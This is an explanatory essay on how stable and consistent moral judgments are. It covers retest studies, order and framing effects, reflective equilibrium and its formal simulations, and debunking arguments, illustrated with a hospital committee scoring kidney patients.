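Smells, tastes and evening tiredness seem to explain little of the inconsistency in people's moral judgments. Researchers can measure its size directly by asking people the same question again about an unchanged case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that people expect moral judgments to be steadier than matters of taste. Nobody objects when a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, with no reason for the change, seems to have made a mistake.

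### The same six dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited people online, nearly all of them British, and gave them six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later they judged the same acts again in the same order. The characters had new names, which made the stories harder to recognize. Excluding people who failed an attention check left 288 participants.

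| Dilemma | Correlation between the two weeks | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Many of the changes were small, but those that crossed the midpoint averaged 3.6 points, roughly a move from 2 to 5 or 6. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

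The notation for performance errors helps to interpret the correlation. A person's two ratings of a dilemma are s + δ + e₁ and s + δ + e₂, where only the noise, e, differs between the weeks. Let V be the variance of s + δ across people and σ² the variance of the noise. If the noise in one week is unrelated to the noise in the other, the two ratings have covariance V, and each has variance V + σ², so the correlation is

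r = V / (V + σ²).

With r = 0.66, about two thirds of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest is noise. Some of those lasting differences may be slips, since a participant who misreads a dilemma the same way both times will look consistent.

The share of ratings that crossed the midpoint also gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts were slips. Suppose everyone has a settled verdict on each dilemma, and every answer has the same chance, v, of departing from it. Two answers conflict when exactly one departs, which has probability 2v(1 − v). Setting this equal to 14% makes v about 8%. The same rate of conflict would require more slips if they were concentrated in fewer places. For instance, if 28% of answers were coin tosses and the rest never varied, 14% of answers would conflict and 14% would be slips.

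The evidence so far doesn't suggest that people are much steadier about other moral questions, even though such dilemmas are hard by design. An earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas, by Helzer and colleagues, also found a correlation of 0.66, and the correlations for moral questionnaires that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found them similarly stable on three measures.

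The changes were spread across many participants rather than made mostly by a few erratic people. The last column below shows what we would expect if every participant had the same 14% chance of crossing the midpoint on each dilemma.

| Dilemmas on which a person's rating crossed the midpoint | Participants | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
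| Three | 4% | 3% |
| Four | 1% | Under 1% |

The two columns are close, so most of the participants seem to have been about equally prone to reversing a verdict.

### Why a third week matters

A change of verdict isn't a slip if the person thought the case over and found a good reason to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore asked the participants back for a third week, and 241 of them remained in the analysis.

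The third answer helps distinguish noise from changes made for good reasons. Setting the midpoint aside, if every change is noise and a person has the same chance of giving each verdict every week, then a third verdict that follows two conflicting ones is equally likely to match either. Half of the people who changed their verdict should therefore change it back. Out of every 100 answers, 14 change in the second week, and 7 of those would change again in the third. Another 7 changes in the third week would come from the 86 answers that had held steady, a rate of only 8%. If people change their verdicts for good reasons, they should mostly keep the new ones.

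People who had changed their verdict on a dilemma were more likely to change it again. Between the second and third weeks, their odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times as high as those of people who hadn't already crossed it on that dilemma. In the example with pure noise, they would be about eleven times as high. Some changes of mind may therefore have lasted, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers' analysis also allowed for differences between participants and between dilemmas.

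Participants' own accounts support the same conclusion. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it outside the study. These people made 16% to 19% of the changes, roughly their share of the sample, so they changed their answers hardly more often than anyone else. Self-reports are weak evidence, since people often don't know why they judge as they do. But scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness also barely predicted who would change.

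Growing confidence doesn't explain the changes, because ratings that stayed on the same side of the midpoint were about as likely to become milder as more extreme. The order of the dilemmas can't explain them either, since each person saw the same order every week. Mood, tiredness or distraction might have contributed, but the study didn't measure them.

### Noise in the verdict or in the answer

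The third week gives good evidence that most changes were random, but not that the randomness was in people's moral judgment. Write e = u + m, where u is noise in the verdict a person reaches and m is noise in recording it, such as clicking 5 when 4 or 6 would have done as well. If the two are unrelated, then

σ² = variance of u + variance of m.

Repeating the question reveals only the combined noise from judging and from recording the verdict, since either kind would make people change their answers and then change them back. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people's real verdicts might be much steadier than their answers to a questionnaire.

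This explanation has some support. Nearly a fifth of those who returned for the second week failed the attention check. The researchers excluded them, but some who passed may not have been paying much attention either. Few people reversed their rating of Transplant, but those who did moved by an average of 4.6 points out of a possible 6, about as much as if they had read the scale backwards.

Skimming a dilemma, though, is a performance error, like skimming a patient's file, and not a measurement error. Only a mismatch between the verdict and the recorded answer belongs to m. Participants in the study of choices between kidney patients could undo a choice but rarely did, so noticed misclicks are probably not the main cause here. It is harder to know whether people would skim so much if the patients were real.

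Some participants, like a committee member who has never made up their mind about smoking, may also have had no settled view for their answers to depart from.

### Which case comes first

Researchers can also vary something that shouldn't matter and see whether verdicts change. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the order of moral dilemmas. The order affected people's answers in a series made up of one kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series. The researchers concluded that such effects are not always large and do not always appear.

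Later work helps explain why order effects come and go. People who judge Footbridge first usually say that pushing the stranger is bad, and then tend to say the same about turning the trolley in Bystander. People who judge Bystander first usually accept turning the trolley but still condemn the push. In the blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says they "dig in their heels". Order therefore affects the verdict on Bystander much more than the verdict on Footbridge. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel suggest a general rule in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012): order affects only judgments of acts that people normally accept, and only when an act they normally reject comes immediately before.

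Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three, although philosophers know these cases well and think about principles for a living. The order also seemed to affect the principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the study, 62% of those who had seen Bystander first said that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%.

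In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether those philosophers had answered too quickly or had never made up their minds. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Bystander and either Footbridge or a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

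| | Bystander first | Bystander second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Bystander (1 = extremely good, 7 = extremely bad) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Footbridge and Bystander equally | 24% | 45% |
| Rated the trapdoor and Bystander equally | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specializing in ethics who rated their two cases equally | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers who rated their two cases equally | 42% | 52% |

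On average, people rated turning the trolley as slightly good if they judged it first and slightly bad if they judged it second. The effect looked larger among specialists in ethics than among other philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. Order also had no less effect on philosophers who said they had expertise on these cases or had held a stable opinion before the study. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

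However, the effect on principles did not reappear in the later study, where 59% of philosophers accepted the principle about means and side effects after seeing Bystander first, and 62% after seeing it second. That study used a different mix of cases, so it wasn't an exact replication, but the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

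Wording had a larger effect than order. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some people read how many would be saved, and others read how many would die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report a related effect from six studies with 719 people. Which of two acts people judge more moral can depend on which of two equivalent ways researchers ask the question.

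### From framing to unreliability

Sinnott-Armstrong had argued in 2008 that such results threaten moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer can't infer them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out the argument, which counts effects of both order and wording as framing effects. In slightly different words, it runs:

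1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. If intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that (3) is true.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

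If someone would call turning the trolley wrong under one description and permissible under another, and the descriptions differ in nothing that matters, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken, even if no one knows which. Sinnott-Armstrong adds that people who don't think moral verdicts are true or false can still call this way of reaching them unacceptable. On the shared-core claim, realists and their opponents can agree that the order of two stories shouldn't decide a verdict.

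Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 but argues that premise 2 is too strong. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but that doesn't make every belief based on it unjustified. Justification depends on how likely a frame is to determine the verdict, and Sinnott-Armstrong never calculated this. He did say that a belief isn't justified if the believer should give it a 45% chance of being wrong.

Demaree-Cotton estimates the missing figure from the difference between groups. In one experiment, participants judged a case in which Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a defect. They saw versions in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who saw the stranger version first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who saw the friend version first. So at least 22% of people would have answered differently in the other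 order, which leaves at most 78% who would have given the same answer. Across about thirty effects of this kind, the average share who would not have changed was 80%.

### How far the 80% can be trusted

The figure is too high if frames push people in different directions. Suppose 24% of people rate two cases equally in one order and 45% do in the other. Perhaps only 21% of people would change their answer if the order changed. But all of the 24% might change to "not equal" while a different 45% changed to "equal", in which case 69% would have changed. The group percentages are the same either way. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object to all the earlier studies on this ground. They tested four kinds of framing effect by having the same people judge under both frames. Even this method needs a comparison group, because some people will change their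 verdicts when the frame stays the same. In the retest study, 14% of verdicts changed over a week.

In another way, the figure makes moral judgment look worse than the evidence requires. If 20% of people would give opposite verdicts under two frames, and each frame is equally common, only half of their verdicts have to be wrong. The framing effect then establishes a minimum error rate of 10%, far below 45%. The actual rate could be higher, because the other 80%, who would give the same verdict under both frames, could all be wrong by the moral truth or even by their own standards.

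Several frames may also affect a verdict at once. If each of three frames independently had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection but knows of no research on how frames combine, and the frames might well cancel out or overlap.

The choice of studies matters too. Demaree-Cotton leaves out problems like the disease problem because they ask people to choose a course of action rather than judge it morally. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count that problem as a moral judgment, since other people's lives depend on the choice. By Demaree-Cotton's own method, at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently on the disease problem under the other wording. A hospital committee has to choose between patients, so evidence about choices seems to apply to it.

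However, researchers have mostly studied strange cases where the right answer is hard to see. Outside morality, framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that torturing a child is wrong, and he is surely right. Demaree-Cotton's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that moral intuitions in general are unreliable, but it is less reassuring about hard cases, where people most need a reliable judge.

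### When the first case is evidence about the second

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, question whether it is a mistake to change a verdict because of an earlier case. They distinguish two things that psychologists call order effects. In an updating effect, people answer each question as they go, and what they have already seen affects the next answer. In a genuine ordering effect, people see everything before they answer, and the order still affects their answers.

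An updating effect may just be learning. Someone who has condemned the push in Footbridge may realize that turning the trolley also kills one person to save five, and conclude that turning it is worse than it looked. Horne and Livengood claim only that the effect by itself is no evidence of unreliability, not that every such change is reasonable. Genuine ordering effects are more suspicious, but Horne and Livengood think the evidence for them is weak. They add that memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning are all sensitive to order too, so rejecting every order-sensitive judgment would leave people with very little to rely on.

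The experiments with philosophers partly support this. People rated the first trolley case before they saw the second, so the shift in their verdicts could be updating. The question about means and side effects came after both cases, so it tests for a genuine ordering effect, but that result didn't reappear in the second study.

Still, learning is a poor explanation of the shift among specialists in ethics. Most philosophers in the second study already knew the trolley problem, and a professor of ethics would probably learn little from reading Footbridge again. The shift also goes mainly one way. If the similarity between the cases is a reason to think worse of turning the trolley, it is equally a reason to think better of pushing the stranger, but people who start with Bystander rate the push only slightly better than people who start with Footbridge do. One might reply that the push is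 so clearly wrong that the weaker opinion, the one about turning the trolley, should give way. A person who held that view on reflection could endorse the change.

On the hospital committee, whether a member wants to rescore earlier files helps distinguish a correction from a slip. Suppose the first file describes a patient who would gain twenty years from a transplant, and the member then gives a lower score than usual to a patient who would gain eight years. The lower score may be a correction if the member has learned that long gains are common this month and wants to rescore last week's files to match. It is a slip if the member wants to leave last week's files alone and agrees that eight years should earn the same points regardless of the order of the files. The hospital could look for such slips by giving the member the same files in a new order a few weeks later. It would also need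 to repeat some files in the old order to see how many scores would have changed anyway.

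## Inconsistencies the judge has not noticed

When the committee member rereads a file and sees that the patient is 47, not 74, the member can tell which score was wrong. With an inconsistency, like the member's two verdicts on missed appointments, it is harder to tell which judgment to correct. There may not even have been a careless mistake, since someone can apply several convictions carefully on different days and never notice that they conflict.

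### Three claims about age

Suppose the member accepts three claims about who should get a kidney:

1. Age should not count. Patients neither gain nor lose points for being a certain age.
2. Expected years of life should count. The more years a transplant would add, the more points a patient earns.
3. Of two otherwise similar patients, the younger should not be preferred.

Each claim sounds fair, and the three tend to come up separately. The member thinks of the first when the hospital revises its policy on discrimination, the second when filling in scores, and the third when an older patient asks whether he still has a chance.

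Then the committee considers Carla, who is 40, and Dan, who is 65. They have the same illness, have spent equally long on dialysis, and earn 45 points each for everything except years of life. A transplant would add about 18 years to Carla's life and 10 to Dan's, and the difference is due only to their ages. At one point per year, Carla scores 63 and Dan scores 55. The cut-off is 60, so Carla goes on the shortlist and Dan doesn't, which violates the third claim.

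The member can keep any two of the three claims. All three together conflict only because the number of years a transplant adds depends on the recipient's age. If a transplant added ten years at any age, the member could keep all three.

| What the member gives up | Carla | Dan | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 3: the younger patient may come first | 63 | 55 | Carla |
| Claim 2: years of life earn nothing | 45 | 45 | Neither |
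| Claim 1: older patients get points to make up for the years they can't gain | 63 | 63 | Both |

The member could also remove the contradiction by qualifying a claim. One option is to say that nobody should prefer the younger patient *for being younger*, which lets Carla come first because of her extra years. Another is to use years of life only to decide between patients of the same age. A third is to forbid counting age *against* older patients, which still allows Dan's eight extra points. The member could also treat all three claims as considerations to weigh, not as rules. They would then no longer contradict one another, but the member would have to decide how much weight to give each.

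The member could also deny that there is a clash, because Carla has more to gain and so the two patients aren't "otherwise similar". If the member always understood the phrase that way, claim 3 never applied to this pair and no standard has to change. If the member adopts that reading only now, to avoid the clash, they are adding a new qualification to claim 3.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually deal with such clashes using Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting judgments and principles until the two are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two versions. In the narrow version, people find principles that fit their initial judgments and change those judgments only slightly. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant theories from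 other fields, and they may give up any of their initial judgments. The committee member might ask, for instance, whether someone who has lived 65 years has already had a fair share of life.

People who start with different judgments, like Singer's two societies, can follow this method properly and reach different conclusions. Someone who firmly believes at the start that killing at random is a duty might still believe it in equilibrium.

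The order of repairs could matter too. If Carla and Dan are the first hard case the member meets, the member may give up claim 3 and go on counting years of life. If the first hard case instead involves a rich patient and a poor one, and the rich patient would gain more years only because rich people tend to live longer, the member may decide that years of life shouldn't count. The case of Carla and Dan would then raise no conflict among the member's claims.

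Rawls conceded that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the result could depend on the "course of reflection itself", but he set the question aside. T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to find the step where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If both decided well, he accepts that both views may be equally justified. This reasonably answers the charge of relativism, but the committee still has to give Dan a score.

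### Simulated reasoners

For a long time, nobody could check how often the method leads to a single result, because descriptions of it were too vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can carry out. A simulated reasoner has a set of commitments, C, and a theory, T, made up of one or more principles. Both come from a fixed stock of sentences with known logical links. The program rates each combination by

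Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account measures how well T fits C. Systematicity is higher when T implies a lot from few principles. Faithfulness in this formula means closeness to the commitments the reasoner started with, not the fit between a judge's verdicts and standards. The program picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

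In one example, the reasoner starts with four commitments. Three follow from a single principle, and the fourth conflicts with one of those three. The program drops the fourth because doing so fits best with the other commitments. In another example, five commitments fit two rival principles equally well. The program picks one of the principles at random and gives up two of the five commitments. Which two it gives up depends on the principle it picks.

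The five initial commitments in the second example didn't contradict each other. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) works through a trolley example in which the starting verdicts are also consistent. The program starts with three: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may turn the trolley, and nobody may push a man off the bridge. It ends with the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, and with the verdict that turning the trolley is wrong. It gave up a verdict to get a simpler theory. For a person who doesn't mind having complicated standards, that change would not be a self-endorsed correction.

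Freivogel also ran 26,000 simulations on random sets of sentences. About half (13,621) reached an endpoint where no better state was available and the theory matched the commitments exactly. Of these, 77% could reach only one such endpoint, and the rest could reach several from the same start, depending on how the program broke ties. When two reasoners started with different commitments and each had only one possible endpoint, they reached the same one in 27% of cases.

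The process did bring reasoners closer together. Only 7% of pairs started with commitments that could be combined without contradiction, but 31% of the paired endpoints could be. In a separate test of every possible starting point, hundreds of starting points typically led to about 22 endpoints. However, every sentence was accepted at at least one endpoint and rejected at others.

These percentages describe random sentences without any content, so they don't predict how often people would agree. They also depend on the weights. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tested four variants of the model and found that all four were good at producing consistent commitments, but that their other results depended too much on the set-up to allow a general conclusion about their performance. A judge who wants to use the method therefore needs a view about how much weight to give simplicity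 compared with keeping old opinions, and many judges have never formed one.

Beisbart and colleagues' program considers every sentence at once, so it can't test whether the order of cases matters. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which ten reasoners take cases one at a time. Each reasoner's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a reasoner can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new typical case or change the limit.

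Reasoners who started with different rules ended up with nearly ten different equilibria. Those who started with the same rule often drifted apart too, and the more intuitions they had, the further they drifted, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. Considering the cases in different orders pushed them further apart. The reasoners did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they had nearly everything in common, including the order of the cases. The model may exaggerate the effect of order, because its reasoners never reopen a case they have decided, whereas a hospital committee can.

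### What people do about a clash

People often deal with inconsistencies without looking for a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe moral consistency reasoning, in which someone compares two similar cases that received opposite verdicts and looks for a morally relevant difference. If there isn't one, a verdict has to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents their 2012 account as an optimistic response to evidence of confused moral thinking. On this account, people's ordinary reasoning habits are well suited to resolving conflicts between quick emotional reactions and slower thought.

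A colleague could reason this way with the committee member. Last month the member gave 62 points to a 40-year-old with heart disease who would gain only ten years from a transplant. Dan would also gain ten years and matches her in everything else that earns points, but he got 55. The member can raise Dan's score, lower hers, or reply that she has had less of her life. That reply is serious and would resolve the inconsistency, but it makes age count, so the member would have to give up claim 1.

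The member may need the colleague to notice the inconsistency. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK. In both, people were more likely to recognize inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. They also spent longer checking other people's judgments, but this explained only a small part of the difference. Making people accountable for their answers had no effect, which counts against the idea that they were protecting their own opinions.

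*Fallible but improvable* (2026) examined what people do when they can judge the same cases again. In its largest experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. Everyone then rated the cases again. Some saw the cases one at a time, some saw each pair on one screen, and some also saw their earlier ratings and had to say whether those ratings were consistent.

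| What happened to the inconsistent pairs | One at a time | Together | Together, after the consistency question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closed | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Gap narrowed | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| No change | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Gap widened | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The total gap over the five pairs fell from 5.1 points to 3.7 when people saw the cases one at a time, and to 3.0 when they saw them together. Chance variation in ratings doesn't explain this drop, because it would have closed some gaps but opened others in pairs that had matched, leaving the average gap across all pairs about the same. So people tend to repair inconsistencies, especially when they can see both cases at once.

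Asking people about their consistency made no reliable difference beyond that. Those who admitted an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it alone, and others fixed inconsistencies they had never admitted. It is harder to tell how many people explained an inconsistency away, because someone who thought they had found a relevant difference between two cases would leave the ratings unchanged, and so would someone who didn't care.

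People sometimes become less confident in a principle when it clashes with their verdict on a case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used the Transplant dilemma, in which someone can kill one person to save five dying patients with the organs. Almost everyone condemns this, yet most people also agree that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". In the first experiment, people who had just judged Transplant agreed with this principle less than people who had judged other cases (d = 0.79). The difference remained among the 67 who came back about six hours later (d = 0.59).

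In those two sessions, people might have lowered their ratings to look consistent and then repeated them. A second experiment therefore included people who rated the principle only after the six-hour delay. Those who had judged Transplant still agreed with the principle less, although nobody had pointed out the clash. The effect was smaller, and the two groups compared had only 53 people in total.

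Horne and colleagues conclude that people revised a moral belief, but some may have come to understand the principle better. The paper mentions that a reader might not at first take "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. Someone who agreed with the principle on that milder reading, then withdrew their agreement on seeing what it covered, kept the same standards and corrected a mistake about whether the principle expressed them. Horne and colleagues also suggest that people with very strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, may deny that the principle applies to the case, though the experiments didn't test this.

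### Which claim has to go

Noticing the clash over Carla and Dan is a self-endorsed correction, because the member's belief that the committee could respect all three claims at once was a mistake by the member's own standards for reasoning. People whose metaethical views give them different reasons to value consistency can agree that this belief was a mistake without agreeing about age.

Whether the repair is also a self-endorsed correction depends on why the member held each claim. Perhaps the member accepted claim 3 only because it seemed to follow from claim 1. It doesn't follow, because the younger patient can come first for some reason other than age. Once the member sees this, the member has no reason left to hold claim 3, and dropping it corrects an error. Or perhaps the member accepts claim 3 because of a deeper conviction that people don't matter less when they have less time left.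 That conviction counts against claim 2, so the member could drop claim 2 as the mistake instead.

But the member may hold all three claims equally firmly, for unrelated reasons. In that case, giving up any of them changes the member's standards. Dan's score could become 45, stay at 55 or rise to 63, and the original standards give no reason to prefer any of these. Two members who began with the same three claims and had never disagreed about a patient could each repair the inconsistency and then disagree about Dan.

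The member might reasonably leave such a clash unresolved for a while, because giving up a claim just to be consistent could mean giving up the wrong one. A later case may give the member a reason to choose. But the committee can't wait indefinitely. If it shortlists Carla without Dan, it has acted against claim 3, even if every member still believes it.

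## Where correcting errors ends and debunking intuitions begins

A colleague might try to settle the clash over Carla and Dan by explaining why the committee member holds one of the three claims. The colleague might say that the member refuses to prefer younger patients only because a hospital once turned away the member's elderly grandmother. This is a debunking argument, which aims to show that a moral judgment lacks support because of what causes it. Even if the colleague is right about the grandmother, the member may not have to give up the claim. Some people distrust convictions that come from a family grievance, while others would think the grievance had taught them how it feels to be old and refused treatment.

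Debunking arguments combine a factual premise about what influences a verdict with at least one normative premise, usually that the influence shouldn't count. The normative premises suggest a way to tell corrections from changes of standards:

A challenge to a verdict is a correction if the judge already holds every normative premise it needs. If it needs one that the judge rejects or has never held, it revises the judge's standards.

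On this test, the same argument can correct one person's error but revise another's standards. A member who already distrusts convictions that come from grievance only has to learn a fact about the grandmother, while one who trusts them would also have to change their mind about what makes a conviction trustworthy.

### A juror and a defendant's race

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2010) gives an example of what would be, for most people, a correction. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. If juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, some of those decisions are unfair. A juror who has always thought race irrelevant can accept this without adopting a new moral standard. The juror may be shocked because they believed respectable citizens could never do such a thing,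 but that belief was a factual mistake about jurors.

The juror still has to work out what to change. Averages over many juries don't show whether race affected this juror's vote. Even if the juror would have acquitted a white defendant on the same evidence, the mistake could be treating black defendants too harshly or white ones too leniently. The juror has to decide which by applying their own standards about evidence and reasonable doubt.

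Greene concedes that the argument would not persuade someone who defends racism. Persuading that person would mean revising their standards, and nearly everyone else would consider the revision a great improvement. So the test doesn't separate good changes from bad ones.

### Trusting disgust

The bioethicist Leon Kass wrote the essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997) after the cloning of a sheep had made human cloning seem possible. In it, he defended people who trust their disgust at an act. Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but he thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people can't fully put into words. One of his examples was incest between father and daughter. He thought people's horror at it isn't suspect just because they can't fully justify it.

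*Selective Debunking Arguments* examines whether a "yuck" reaction alone is a good enough reason to think a practice wrong. Judges' standards differ on this, so an argument that dismisses disgust can be a correction for some and not for others. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) gives such an argument, and *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016) sets it out in detail. The argument concerns Joe and Jane, siblings who grew up apart, fell in love as adults, and take precautions against having children.

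1. People are inclined to condemn all incest because of an emotional response whose function is to prevent children with genetic diseases.
2. Joe and Jane's relationship carries no special risk of producing such children.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, and there is no additional reason to condemn the relationship, people ought not to condemn it.
4. There is no additional reason.
5. So people ought not to condemn it.

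Greene thinks the research on juries only helps people apply values they already have, whereas this argument challenges some people's values. By the dividing test, it challenges the values of only some of those who condemn Joe and Jane. Someone who believes every condemnation needs a reason beyond a feeling already holds premise 3. Kass would reject that premise, or say that his revulsion is a sign of an additional reason that nobody has managed to state.

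Lott objects that the biology of disgust is irrelevant. People who look for a good reason to condemn Joe and Jane and find none should stop condemning them, wherever their disgust comes from. If they do find one, the origin of their disgust doesn't refute it. This is correct for people who never treated the feeling as evidence. But the biology does matter for people who trust disgust a little, as they might trust a hunch that a stranger is lying. If they learn that disgust responds to a danger that is absent here, they have less reason to trust it in this case.

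### Pushing with one's own hands

The footbridge case tests an influence on moral judgment that hardly anyone defends. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues asked separate groups to judge four ways of dropping the man in front of the trolley.

| How the man leaves the footbridge | People who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
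| Someone beside him opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
| Someone far away opens a trapdoor with a switch | 63% |

Touch and distance made little difference, but personal force (Greene's term, roughly, for pushing) nearly halved approval. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), people tend to regard direct physical force as morally irrelevant, though they readily cite intentions and causing harm as reasons for their verdicts. Most people therefore seem to hold the normative premise already, so an argument from it should count as a correction for them.

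Correcting for force would change fewer judgments than it seems. In these groups, 69% condemned pushing by hand and 41% condemned using the trapdoor with the nearby switch. If the trapdoor only makes people more willing to approve, force accounts for 28 of the 69 percentage points, or about two fifths of the condemnations. The rest would remain even if people ignored force completely.

The premise also doesn't settle which verdict to change. If force is irrelevant, the push and the trapdoor deserve the same verdict, but a judge could either accept both or condemn both. Demaree-Cotton, in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, argues that whether an irrelevant influence discredits a belief depends on how the influence works. Suppose imagining the push makes people notice that they would be killing someone, a fact they half overlook when they imagine a switch. Force would then be irrelevant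 in itself but would draw attention to something that matters. In that case, the verdicts on the trapdoor would need correcting. If the thought of pushing only frightens people, the verdicts on the push would need correcting instead.

### Singer's and Greene's larger conclusion

Singer and Greene want to discredit more than the effect of force. Their target is deontology, the family of moral theories on which rights and duties can forbid an act even when it would have the best consequences. They favour consequentialism, on which consequences are all that ultimately matters. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues roughly as follows:

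1. People condemn the push but accept turning the trolley because the thought of close-up violence sets off an emotional response and the thought of a switch doesn't.
2. This response evolved in small groups, where people could harm one another only at close quarters.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago.
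4. So there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.
5. One death is a lesser tragedy than five.
6. So people should push the man, just as they should turn the trolley.

Nearly everyone can accept premise 3, but step 4 follows only if the cases don't differ in any other way that matters. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means will say they do. Singer replies that most people would divert the trolley onto a loop where a man's body stops it, although this also uses him as a means. In Mikhail's version of the loop case, though, people were almost evenly divided. Even someone who rejects the distinction between means and side effects needs another premise to get from "a lesser tragedy" to "the right thing to do".

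Singer thinks the preference for fewer deaths is not a product of evolution in the way that the horror of pushing is. He compares it to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. A committee member who thinks it right to give a brother extra points doesn't judge by that axiom. Singer's argument could persuade the member to adopt the axiom, but this would revise the member's standards.

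Singer also relied on a finding that people who approved of the push took longer to answer, which suggested that they had reasoned their way past their first reaction. Greene later accepted that the response times in that experiment didn't support this. A better experiment in 2008 found that a distracting task slowed the answers that favoured saving more lives. Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the theory would also predict fewer of those answers, but the task didn't reduce them.

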